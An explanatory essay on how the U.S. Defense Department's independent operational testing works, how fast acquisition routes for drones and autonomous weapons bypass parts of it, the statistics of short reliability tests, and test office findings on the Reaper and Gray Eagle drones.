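# Fast fielding and the independent testing of autonomous systems

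## Independent weapons testing and the fast routes to the field

Armed forces test a new weapon in two broad stages. Engineers first look for faults in the design, and later ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. In the United States, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) in 1983. This separate office inside the Pentagon supervises the second stage and gives the Secretary of Defense and Congress its own judgement of the results. Congress and the Pentagon have also created several faster routes for getting equipment to troops. Drones and other autonomous systems have often used these routes, and some reached units before the test office had finished its work.

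The military has long faced the question of whether that haste weakens independent testing. AI companies, which let outside evaluators examine some models before release, have faced it more recently. This section starts with the ordinary rules because each fast route consists largely of exceptions to them.

### One weapon from design to full production

The Pentagon's most expensive purchases fall into a legal category called major defence acquisition programmes. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the path they normally take. If the Army were buying an armed drone in this category, a team of buyers and testers, including test office staff, would write a test and evaluation master plan early on. The plan would list the tests to come, the resources they need and the criteria for judging the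 drone. The test office would have to approve it.

Developmental testing follows. Contractors, laboratories and Pentagon organisations check the design's progress, for example by testing whether the engine overheats or the radio link drops in rain. The people who built the drone do much of this work, which is reasonable because the aim is to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Late in this stage, military testers may also run an operational assessment, an early and partial check of how the drone would perform when used by soldiers. Officials can use the results when they decide whether to start low-rate initial production, a limited run.

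The limited run is partly meant to supply drones for the initial operational test, the main test, in which soldiers rather than company pilots operate drones from the production line. The Army's operational test agency (each service has one) runs the test under a plan that the test office has approved, and test office staff monitor it. The testers must determine whether the drone is effective, meaning that it accomplishes its mission when representative troops use it against a realistic threat, and whether it is suitable, meaning reliable, safe and supportable enough for field use. A drone that finds its targets but spends most of the week waiting for spare parts could be effective but unsuitable. Where it applies, live fire testing adds evidence on how well the system survives enemy munitions and how much damage its own weapons do.

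The Director then writes a report, which under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the initial operational test is complete, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as that test. The Pentagon also may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the Director has submitted the report and the defence committees of Congress have received it. The restriction on going beyond low-rate production was still in force in November 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*.

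The term "low-rate" production can mislead, because a great many weapons can reach units before the one production decision that the law restricts. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

### What makes the tester independent

Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The office is part of the Secretary of Defense's staff and is separate from the people in each service who buy weapons and from the agencies that run the tests.

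Its reports have unusual protection under the U.S. Code, which requires that Congress receive each one in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary of Defense did. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot change the text.

Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many drones the Army must buy for the test. The manufacturer's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs that the Pentagon plans to give them when the system is used in war, such as maintenance. The services must hand over test results and records and admit observers on request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of the law. The Director can only advise on developmental testing.

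The Director cannot veto the purchase. The Director's report has to arrive before the full-rate decision, but senior officials can buy a weapon even if the report finds it neither effective nor suitable. The Director's main leverage is indirect and comes earlier, through approval of the test plan. The initial operational test cannot go ahead without an approved plan, and full-rate production cannot go ahead until that test is done. This leverage exists only on programmes that need a full-rate decision, which is one reason the fast routes matter so much.

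Funding is another weak point because the programme pays for its own operational tests, which gives a manager who is over budget a motive to shrink them. GAO found that managers trying to stay on budget and on schedule may see fewer or later tests as a reasonable way to make up for overruns elsewhere. The office also needs people to read plans and watch tests, and the Secretary of Defense cut its staff sharply in 2025.

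### Three faster routes

The urgent-needs process is for troops already in danger. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) describes the version used for Iraq and Afghanistan. An official in the theatre submitted a request, and the theatre commander and then the regional command endorsed it and sent it to the Joint Staff in Washington. To validate a joint need, meaning one shared by more than one service, the Joint Staff had to find that leaving it unmet would seriously endanger personnel or pose a major threat to current operations. A small Pentagon cell then assigned the need to a service or agency, which found someone to build or buy a solution. The services had their own processes for needs specific to one service.

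In the defence act for fiscal 2011, Congress limited this process to equipment that can reach the field in 2 to 24 months, which rules out most new designs. According to GAO, most of the projects it reviewed relied on existing products, sometimes with modifications, and buyers saved time by using existing contracts or by awarding new ones without competition or an agreed price.

The fast routes replace the long sequence of requirements, milestones and full operational testing with a much shorter process that still includes some testing. A 2002 law on rapid acquisition requires an operational assessment under expedited procedures set by the Director. The buyers must report any deficiency to whoever decides on deployment, but the law forbids making a deficiency the determining factor in that decision. A jammer that works half the time may well be worth having if the alternative is no jammer,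 and Congress evidently wanted commanders to know about such faults and remain free to accept them.

Programmes do not need an emergency to use the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2016. Officials need only think they can finish the programme quickly. The middle tier has two tracks. Rapid prototyping is for new technology and aims to produce, within five years, a prototype that works in an operational environment and that troops can go on using. Rapid fielding is for proven technology that needs little further development, so production should begin within six months and fielding should finish within five years.

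Congress exempted middle-tier programmes from much of the Pentagon's general acquisition policy and from the joint requirements process, in which the services agreed on what a system had to do before anyone bought it. Congress also excluded these programmes, whatever they cost, from the legal definition of a major defence acquisition programme. This second exemption matters more for testing because the rule that a weapon cannot leave low-rate production before its initial operational test does not automatically apply to them.

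Buyers must still demonstrate the system's performance and evaluate it for operational use. The test office can also place a programme on its oversight list, which covers programmes whose operational or live fire testing it supervises. The Director must then approve the programme's operational test plan. A large middle-tier programme therefore gets close supervision only if the test office chooses to list it, whereas an ordinary major programme gets it by law.

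The third route is for software, including software inside weapons. Congress set it up in the defence act for fiscal 2020. Within a year of the Pentagon first committing money, developers must show that a first version is useful in operations. They must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Programmes on this route skip the joint requirements process and, like those in the middle tier, do not count as major programmes however much they cost. Testing is supposed to run throughout development, with much of it automated and involving users. The test office keeps its role for programmes on the oversight list.

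The older gate probably could not work for software anyway, because software has no low-rate production run and no factory line to hold back. The version troops use in the autumn may also differ from the one they tested in the spring, so a single large test before a single decision would soon be out of date.

### The law on early fielding reports

In October 2006, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress added a reporting requirement to what is now section 4171 of the U.S. Code. It applies when officials decide to put a major programme into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before the final decision on going beyond low-rate production. The Director must send an early fielding report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use or fund the programme early.

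As in the ordinary report, the Director must assess whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable. Sometimes the Director will have to say that there has been too little testing to judge the system.

Ordinarily the decision waits for the report, but an early fielding report comes after the decision that triggers it and so cannot inform that decision. The law sets no deadline in days for the report, and nothing stops troops from using the system in the meantime. The report can still warn units that already have a drone and show Congress what it is paying for. The duty to report covers only major programmes, but for this purpose these include programmes that the Director designates, so a system from one of the fast routes can be covered.

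### What counts as autonomous

In this field, "autonomous" covers a wide range of machines. A remotely piloted aircraft can have a crew at the controls throughout a flight and still land itself, or fly home if the radio link fails. Other vehicles choose their own path across a desert or a harbour while a human sets their mission. The most autonomous are weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and engage targets without further human action. All of these machines matter to early fielding because testers must judge what each one does when nobody is steering it.

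Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons has a narrower scope. Directive 3000.09 uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for weapons that select and engage targets themselves. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen. Ashton Carter first issued the directive in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both kinds of weapon but excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and mines. A surveillance drone that navigates by itself is therefore outside the directive, though it may still be on the test office's oversight list.

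The directive requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people.

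Much depends on the word "intended". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to weapons that could run fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous purely because of policy. A change in policy or in a software setting could move such a weapon into the autonomous category. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the line between the categories is in the wrong place, because the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets is now a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone delivers the explosive.

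The 2023 version allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reports that the waiver covers most aspects of the review and that the 2012 version had the same provision. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

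It is hard to establish how often the Pentagon has waived the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, which could mean that no weapon qualified or that those that did had received waivers. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason and expected duration (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

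The rules may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to rewrite them. CSIS gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. The January 2023 text was still the latest in July, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Autonomous weapons must still be tested when the senior review is waived. The Department of Defense requires the services to carry out appropriate developmental and operational testing of these weapons "regardless of acquisition pathway", and to test changes made after the initial operational test. But the test office approves plans only for major programmes and for others on its oversight list. If a small autonomous weapon is in neither group, the service that wants it does the testing.

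### Coverage, timing, adequacy and consequence

"Weakened testing" can mean several things, and a fast route may damage one part of the testing system while leaving the rest intact. It helps to consider four measures separately.

The test office must oversee every major programme. It chooses which others to oversee, often because several services will use a system or because Congress has taken an interest. By GAO's count, the oversight list grew from 279 programmes in 2005 to 348 in 2010, then shrank to an average of about 315. A drone that never gets on the list may have been tested well, but the test office will not have supervised the tests.

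Timing concerns whether test results arrive before the decision they are supposed to inform. In 2015 the Navy and the test office disagreed over whether the Navy could put off survivability testing of the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* for several years to protect its deployment schedule. The test was a shock trial, in which the Navy sets off explosives in the water near a crewed ship. The Navy held it in 2021, the year before the ship first deployed.

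Even a test done early enough can be inadequate, meaning too easy, too short or too artificial to support a verdict. For a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer, the test office wanted trials on an uncrewed, remotely controlled ship because anti-ship missiles can't be safely fired at close range towards a ship with sailors aboard. The Navy thought the extra ship was unnecessary. GAO put the cost of settling this dispute and a separate one over the F-35 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

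A test has consequence if its findings change the purchase, the design, or at least what troops know about the weapon they are carrying. In 2001 the test office judged the Predator drone neither effective nor suitable, but the Air Force kept flying it in combat and buying more.

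## What a short test can and cannot show

Even a realistic, well-run test can be too short to support a verdict, and elementary probability shows how short is too short. Suppose a drone fails on a fraction p of its missions, and what happens on one mission does not affect the next. The drone gets through one mission without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a test of n missions turns up at least one failure is whatever remains:

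1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 2% of missions, a test of 30 missions has only about a 45% chance of revealing at least one failure. With 300 missions, the chance rises above 99%.

| True failure rate per mission | 10 missions | 30 missions | 100 missions | 300 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% | 78% |

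A unit that flies ten missions a day completes 30 in three days. At a 2% failure rate, it will have a failure about every five days, so troops may soon run into a fault that the testers missed by chance.

### After a clean run

Testers can use the same formula to set an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. They find the rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations with no complications.

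Thirty missions without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 such missions. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test of this length would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the drone has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

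### Hours between failures

Reliability requirements often specify a mean time between failures, written θ, instead of a failure rate per mission. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/θ). Setting that chance equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence wanted, gives the failure-free test time that demonstrates θ:

T = −θ ln(1 − C)

At 95% confidence the test must run for about three times θ, and at 80% for about 1.6 times.

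The test office's *Extended Range Multi-Purpose (ERMP) Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Quick Reaction Capability* describes an Army test of an early drone before it went to Iraq, which covered 106 flight hours over 30 missions. The calculations here use those hours as an illustration and are not the Army's findings, and the real test had some equipment trouble. If a drone flew 106 hours without a failure, the run would support a mean time between failures of at least about 35 hours at 95% confidence, or 66 hours at 80%. A single failure would lower those figures to about 22 and 35 hours.

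For comparison, the test office's *Reliability Test Planning* uses the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission, or an average of 62.5 hours between failures. A run of 106 hours without failures would just meet that standard at 80% confidence, while 95% confidence would require 187 hours.

Strict tests also reject good equipment. A howitzer twice as reliable as required, averaging 125 hours between failures, would get through those 187 hours without a failure only about 22% of the time. Testers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. SARS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, part of a British defence reliability manual, points out that removing both would take an infinitely long test. Allowing a few failures lowers the producer's risk, but the test then has to be even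 longer.

The formula for T assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so that a machine is as likely to break in its fifth hour as in its five-hundredth. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, writes that testers "expediently assume" this. New equipment often has early faults, and old equipment wears out. The assumption also lets testers add up hours from different machines, as the zero-failure formula in a NASA workshop presentation by Chen (2023) does. Ten drones flown for ten hours each then count the same as one drone flown for a hundred, although none of the ten has come near the age at which a bearing might fail. The design must also stay the same throughout the test, the conditions must resemble those in the field, and everyone must agree on what counts as a failure.

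### Three errors in fifteen trials

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, even when it records some failures. In the Army's test, crews rehearsed 15 attacks without live weapons, and in three of them made procedural mistakes that might have sent fire astray. That is an error rate of 20%, but a quite different true rate could easily have produced the same result.

The usual method is to find the lowest and highest true error rates that would not make the result very surprising. If the true rate were about 4%, crews would make three or more errors in 15 attempts only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 48%, they would make three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 4% to 48%. A commander could accept an error rate of 4% but would probably ground the system at 48%. Ten times as many trials with the same 20% error rate would narrow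 the interval to about 14% to 27%.

Even the wide interval depends on the 15 attempts being independent. All the crews came from one unit and had the same training, so a shared misunderstanding could have caused several errors. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the interval shows.

Short tests are much better at showing that a system is bad than at confirming that a system is good. If the requirement had been an error rate of at most 5%, three errors in 15 would have been strong evidence against the system, because a crew that met the requirement would make three or more errors in less than 4% of such tests. One flight is enough to discover some faults, such as a screen the operator cannot read. A short test before fielding can therefore be worth doing even when it cannot demonstrate reliability.

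### What autonomy adds

These calculations all assume the drone has a single failure rate. But a drone that fails on 2% of missions overall might fail only in fog over snow, which it meets on 4% of missions, and fail there half the time. Thirty missions over a desert range could not reveal that fault, whatever chance the formula gives for p = 2%.

This problem is familiar from ordinary weapons, but it is worse when software interprets the sensor data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems operationally, notes that AI models commonly depend strongly on operating conditions in ways that are hard to predict. An engineer can guess that heat will cause engine problems, but it is much harder to guess which combination of shadow, paint and camera angle will make the software mistake a truck for a tank.

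Three kinds of light, four of weather, four of terrain, three levels of jamming and five types of target make 720 combinations. A test of 30 missions can cover at most 30 of them.

The manual's main remedy is an independent test dataset, which the testers keep from the developers. It must share no examples with the data used to build the model and should include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If developers have seen the test examples, they can adjust the model to them, deliberately or not, and testers can then learn little from the score about how the model performs in new situations. The manual also recommends expanding the dataset over time.

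Operators also make testing harder, because testers have to evaluate a person and a machine working together. They must examine whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. These abilities may change with experience. An operator who has watched a drone identify fifty targets correctly might stop checking the fifty-first, and a two-week test with alert crews would miss that. Flying more missions with the same crew also doesn't replace testing with more crews.

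The third complication is that versions of the same software can perform differently. Training a model twice on the same data can produce different models, and compressing a model to fit a smaller onboard computer can change how it performs. The manual therefore tells testers to record when and how often developers retrain each model, including any retraining during the test.

The manual applies to systems on any acquisition route. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until procedures for testing them mature. When the manual took effect in December 2024, testers had no equivalent instructions for these newer kinds of AI.

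### When the next version arrives before the results

Suppose developers release a new version of a drone's software every R days, and each version replaces the last. Testing starts on the day of release, and the results arrive T days later. If T is shorter than R, troops use the version for T of its R days without results. If T is as long as R or longer, they use it for its whole life without results. The share of a version's life that passes before its results arrive is therefore

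min(1, T/R)

A 60-day test takes up 16% of the time between yearly releases, 67% of the time between releases 90 days apart, and 100% of the time between monthly ones. Doubling the release rate doubles this share until it reaches 100%. If releases come every fortnight, a single test team that needs 60 days per version can test only every fifth version.

If testing takes T days and testers receive the software H days before release, only T − H days of testing remain after release. This is why the test window matters so much to outside evaluators of AI models.

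Software now changes fast enough for this to matter. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert report in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. Schmidt, who approved the manual as the test office's Director, and his co-authors argue that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to keep up with testing when fielding cycles are measured in weeks. There is pressure to make those cycles even shorter. In *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*, Vincent (2026) describes a new group meant to improve small attack drones and ground vehicles faster than the enemy can. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, says the United States adapts too slowly.

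The formula exaggerates the loss because it treats each version as entirely new. If an update only corrects the battery display, last month's evidence about target recognition is probably still good, but it is hard to know that the update changed nothing else. Schmidt and his co-authors describe bugs introduced by updates as a known problem. To catch them, testers run regression tests, repeating old checks on the new version to see whether anything that used to work has broken. They can automate many of these checks and run them overnight, which makes T very small for the faults they cover, but they cannot automate tests of how tired soldiers use the new version in bad weather.

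In fiscal 2024 the test office listed software and firmware updates among the test limitations it had found. It also commonly required the latest software and a plan for regression tests after fixes as conditions for approving test documents. The manual requires a plan for deciding which changes after fielding will trigger new operational testing, but it makes the programme manager responsible for that plan. The programme manager, who is under pressure to deliver updates, therefore has a large say in whether an update is big enough to retest.

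### How far better methods can buy back the time

Counting missions is a crude way to test. Modern statistical methods let testers learn more from fewer missions, but each method replaces test time with an assumption.

Designed experiments reduce the number of missions needed by choosing conditions systematically. In the example with 720 combinations, 25 well-chosen missions can include every possible pair of conditions, such as fog with jamming or snow with a moving target. By 2012, the test office was training its staff in the method to help them judge whether test plans covered a wide enough range of conditions. The planners must assume that they have listed the conditions that matter and that failures come from one or two of them together. The missions can miss a fault that occurs only when fog, snow and jamming are combined. If only one mission includes a particular pair of conditions,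 it will usually miss a fault that appears under that pair one time in ten.

Sequential testing saves time by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want to tell a drone with a 2% failure rate from one with a 10% rate, with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction. A fixed-length test takes 89 missions and allows up to four failures. A standard sequential test with the same risks can accept the drone after 35 missions without a failure, or reject it if two of the first five fail. A drone with the 2% rate has about an even chance of passing at 35 missions. But the testers must set the stopping rule in advance. A manager who ends the test after a good week will pass bad drones more often than the stated risk. The software must also stay the same throughout the test. A test that stops at 35 missions also samples fewer conditions than one that runs to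 89.

Simulation offers almost unlimited trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. GAO has urged the Pentagon to make more use of digital twins, virtual copies of a system that engineers update alongside the real one. A million simulated missions can estimate the simulated drone's failure rate very precisely, but if the simulator renders fog badly, the real drone's rate may be different. Someone has to compare the simulator with live results, and that comparison is weakest in the rare conditions where testers most want to use the simulator. Schmidt and his co-authors treat the F-35's simulator as both an achievement and a warning, because building one that decision-makers could trust proved so hard. The test office has called for independent checks of any model used in operational testing, which is sensible because the company that built the weapon may also have built the model.

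Bayesian methods hold the most promise for short tests. They start from a prior, a summary of earlier evidence about the system, and update it with the new results. In an example from *Reliability Test Planning*, a conventional plan that allows one failure needs 7,780 miles of driving to hold the consumer's risk to 10%. A Bayesian plan needs 2,940 miles and cuts the producer's risk from 58% to 5%.

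Most of the reduction in mileage comes from the prior, which represents the earlier evidence. The conventional mileage corresponds to a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures. Under the exponential formula, a vehicle that just meets this requirement would pass the 2,940-mile test about 57% of the time if testers considered only the new driving. The shorter test is therefore safe only if the earlier evidence is as good as the planners think.

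Earlier evidence usually comes from developmental testing, and *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023) treats it as coming from a related but different distribution. Company pilots on a familiar range will probably have fewer accidents than soldiers in a sandstorm. Analysts can give the older data less weight, but the result may depend heavily on the weight they choose. Suppose a contractor reports 300 missions without a failure, and independent testers fly another 30 without one. Counting all the missions equally puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.9%. Counting each contractor mission as a fifth of a mission raises it to 3.3%, and ignoring them raises it to 10%.

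The test office's *Bayesian Methods* requires planners to state the prior and its origin in advance, and to check how much the conclusion changes under other assumptions. They must also avoid priors so strong that they could learn almost nothing from the operational test. *Reliability Test Planning* adds that testers may not simply average results from different tests, and must score developmental failures by the same rules as operational ones.

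Independence is most at risk in the scoring rule. If the video link drops and the pilot restores it by restarting the ground station, a contractor may log a routine restart where an Army tester would log a mission failure. The U.S. Code bars a contractor that helped develop a system from any part in setting the criteria for collecting data or evaluating performance in its operational test. But a contractor that decides which flights to report and which incidents count can have much the same influence through the prior, without taking part in the operational test.

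Testers can use contractor data and remain independent. If they use it only to choose where to look, for instance by flying more missions in weather where the system did poorly in the company's tests, they still base their verdict on what they see themselves. If they count the data towards the verdict, they keep most of their independence as long as they have the complete logs, rescore every incident under their own rules and decide for themselves how much weight to give the results. Rescoring 300 missions takes time, though less than flying them. Testers become less independent when they are too rushed to do this and accept the contractor's summary as given, because the final figure, issued under the test office's name, then includes the developer's judgement of its own product.

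## Test office reports on drones deployed before testing was complete

In 2007 the Air Force sent an armed drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, to war without first giving it a dedicated operational test. The test office had to judge the Reaper from data that the developer and the Air Force's testers had gathered during developmental testing. The Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's older Predator also went to war before their initial operational tests. The test office wrote about all three for years, so its annual reports contain both its early judgements and the results of later tests.

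### The annual reports as evidence

The law requires the Director to send the Secretary of Defense and Congress a report every year, which the Director's staff prepare and the Director signs. Carroll Quade signed the latest, the test office's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, while performing the duties of Director. Many programmes on the oversight list get an entry of a few pages covering the year's tests, the office's assessment and its recommendations. Each entry is named after its system, so the titles barely change from year to year. Most of the entries used here also record whether the service acted on earlier recommendations, so readers can follow one fault for a decade. The years are fiscal years, so fiscal 2007 began in October 2006.

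The services' own agencies run the tests, and the test office's staff go to watch. The staff made about 750 trips in fiscal 2011, according to the office's *Activity Summary* for that year. Figures such as flight hours, missile hits and breakdowns therefore come from test records. Words such as "effective" and "adequate" are the office's judgement, and a service sometimes judges the same records differently. The entries do not include a reply from the service. An office whose whole job is testing may also tend to want more of it.

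The public reports leave out some findings. In the test office's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), the Director, Thomas Christie, explained that the Secretary and the defence committees also received a classified annex, and that the public version could not name classified programmes. The annex probably holds much of what an enemy would most like to know about a drone, such as how easily someone can jam its radio link.

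The reports also leave out most systems that are not on the oversight list, which had 219 programmes in fiscal 2001 and 311 ten years later. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2000 that the services were fielding smaller systems without adequate testing, and Christie saw little improvement a year later. Small, cheap drones are the least likely to appear in the public record, so it may make early fielding look better than it was.

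The test office's annual reports give a partial count of its early fielding reports. The office completed at least one in fiscal 2009, on the Gray Eagle. In the *FY 2010 Annual Report*, Michael Gilmore, by then the Director, counted one to the Secretary and Congress, on a new class of warship, and mentioned another to the Secretary, on the air defences around Washington. In fiscal 2011 the office sent four, on a torpedo with new software, a naval communications terminal, a bomb and one drone, the MQ-8B unmanned helicopter.

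Over the same two years, the office sent Congress 20 of the ordinary reports that precede a full-rate production decision. Early fielding reports were therefore a small part of its work, and few of them concerned drones. The rise from one to four is weak evidence of increasing haste, because the numbers are tiny and the reporting requirement doesn't cover many systems.

Gilmore wrote that fielding a system rapidly does not mean bypassing its tests. The office sent early fielding reports to the services and to the commands that would use the equipment.

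### The Reaper

The Reaper is a larger and more heavily armed successor to the Predator. A crew on the ground flies it by satellite link and can attack with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound guided bombs. The Air Force wanted it to be a "hunter-killer" that would find targets with its own sensors, even through cloud, and destroy them.

Three years earlier, in its fiscal 2004 entry, *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System*, the test office had warned that units might take the aircraft into combat before anyone had tested it independently. The Air Force planned to order 23 of 55 aircraft before the initial operational test, which would be the first dedicated operational test. Before then, the Air Force's test agency would only write an assessment based on developmental tests. That assessment had no budget of its own, and no decision depended on it.

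Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat units, then ordered fielding to begin in 2007. The test office reported in its fiscal 2006 entry, *MQ-9 Reaper Hunter-Killer Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, that testing had not followed the approved plan. Nobody had scheduled an operational evaluation of the missiles and bombs in time for deployment. The office asked for a new plan and for representative aircraft to test before fielding.

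The test office's fiscal 2007 entry on the Reaper reported that the Air Force had deployed a system to the Middle East and Central Asia without dedicated operational testing, and had never carried out the plan approved in 2005. The evidence on the deployed version included an evaluation of only three missions. In two other missions, the developmental test team had successfully used Hellfires and guided bombs. The office found that the Reaper had a limited combat capability, but that the testing had been too unrealistic to properly assess its effectiveness or suitability. The office was still preparing its early fielding report after the deployment.

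Commanders had little independent evidence that the Reaper's weapons worked when they deployed the aircraft, but their trust in the weapons seems to have been justified. The test office reported in fiscal 2008 that the Reaper had delivered its missiles and bombs effectively in combat. The Air Force finished the initial operational test that year, and the Director's report went to Congress in March 2009. Its summary, *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, reports that 29 of 35 bombs and 24 of 27 missiles hit and destroyed their targets.

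The office judged the Reaper effective as a killer and suitable for use, and considered the test adequate for assessing that role. It could not assess the Reaper as a hunter because the Air Force had not properly integrated the radar. The Air Force had named three essential capabilities: hunting, killing and exchanging data over military networks. The test fully confirmed only the killing capability. The Air Force had deferred 14 other requirements to a later test. The office also asked for further testing outside desert-like climates.

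The Reaper averaged 32.8 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 500. The office thought the 500-hour requirement was unachievable and recommended a more realistic one. It also accepted crews' reports that the failures had not stopped them from accomplishing their missions. That may be sensible, but a reader who saw only the word "suitable" would not know that the aircraft had missed its reliability requirement by a factor of 15.

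Testing of the remaining capabilities then slowed. In fiscal 2009 the test office noted that the Air Force had not acted on either of the office's recommendations from the year before, which were to write a new test plan and to start a serious programme to improve reliability. No one had completed a test of the Reaper's protection against computer attack either. Operating the radar still required a third person in a ground station built for two.

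*MQ-9 Reaper*, the test office's fiscal 2011 entry, explains that requests for urgent combat upgrades and faster production had taken priority over the software that the formal programme needed. The planned test of the finished version slipped from 2013 to 2014, and a guided-bomb test halted in 2010 by software faults was still on hold. The Air Force had permission to build 48 aircraft a year, but the programme had no current approved test plan.

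This is the most direct evidence in the three cases that early fielding can weaken later testing. Once a drone is in combat, its users keep asking for changes, which compete with the work needed to finish and test the original design. But this explanation comes from the office itself, and the radar might have been late anyway. The same entry also shows why the Air Force chose as it did, because the office considered the Reaper effective in combat and praised how quickly the programme had met new needs.

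The Air Force also chose not to hold a full-rate production decision for the newer version of the Reaper. The test office reported that the Air Force would buy all the planned aircraft as low-rate production. This left the test office with much less leverage over the programme.

The hunter role had its operational test in 2016, eight years after the initial one. By then the Air Force had received 207 of 350 planned aircraft. In *MQ-9 UAS*, the test office found the newer version neither effective as an all-weather hunter nor suitable. Its radar kept failing in flight, and neither the crews nor the contractor's technicians could reliably set it up. The testers abandoned the radar trials. Crews struggled even with simple radar tasks that crews had managed with the older version in 2013. With the video camera, they could still search an area if told where to look, and could still hit targets.

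The Air Force fielded the new version in May 2017 and flew it in combat the next month. The test office reported later that year that engineers had fixed the overheating found in 2016. Ten years after the Reaper was first used in combat, the radar still could not search a wide area.

### The early Gray Eagle

The Army was in a similar hurry in 2009. The Secretary of Defense had called for more surveillance over Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Army decided to deploy two early versions of the drone that became the Gray Eagle. The first unit had four aircraft, 17 soldiers and 24 contractor staff.

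Before the unit left for Iraq, the Army combined the unit's training with an operational test. The Army's test command ran the test at the contractor's site in California, under a plan that the test office had approved. The unit flew 106 hours over 30 missions. The test office called the event an excellent example of combining training and testing for a rapid deployment. It concluded that the unit used the drone effectively and would give commanders more surveillance than they had.

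The office also found many problems. Across 53 reports, the drone misplaced targets by an average of 31 metres, against a requirement of 25, and the office thought this could make precision weapons less effective. Developers had not finished the satellite link, so the unit could not demonstrate control of the aircraft beyond the line of sight. The main radio link had no working encryption. The ground station was unreliable, so the unit used an older Predator station as a backup.

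Crews fired no live weapons. They made procedural mistakes in three of 15 simulated engagements. The office told the Army to complete the unit's training with helicopters and artillery, including live fire, before using the drone for such attacks in combat.

Some of the faults were in the operators' working conditions. The operator watched the drone's video in a six-by-seven-inch window and could not enlarge it without removing other data from the screen. Air conditioning meant for the electronics blew onto the operators' heads and necks, so they wore hats and gloves even when it was over 35°C outside. They also shared three headsets, and several fell ill during the test, possibly because of the headsets or the cold air. A contractor checking a list of specifications could easily miss such problems, which soldiers notice within days.

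The office completed the early fielding report in September 2009, too late to inform the deployment, because the unit had finished moving to Iraq in August. The Director also told Congress, in *Extended Range Multi-Purpose (ERMP) Unmanned Aircraft System Quick Reaction Capability*, that the early fielding report did not replace the full report required before full-rate production. But the soldiers who took the drone to Iraq already knew about the faults because they had found them.

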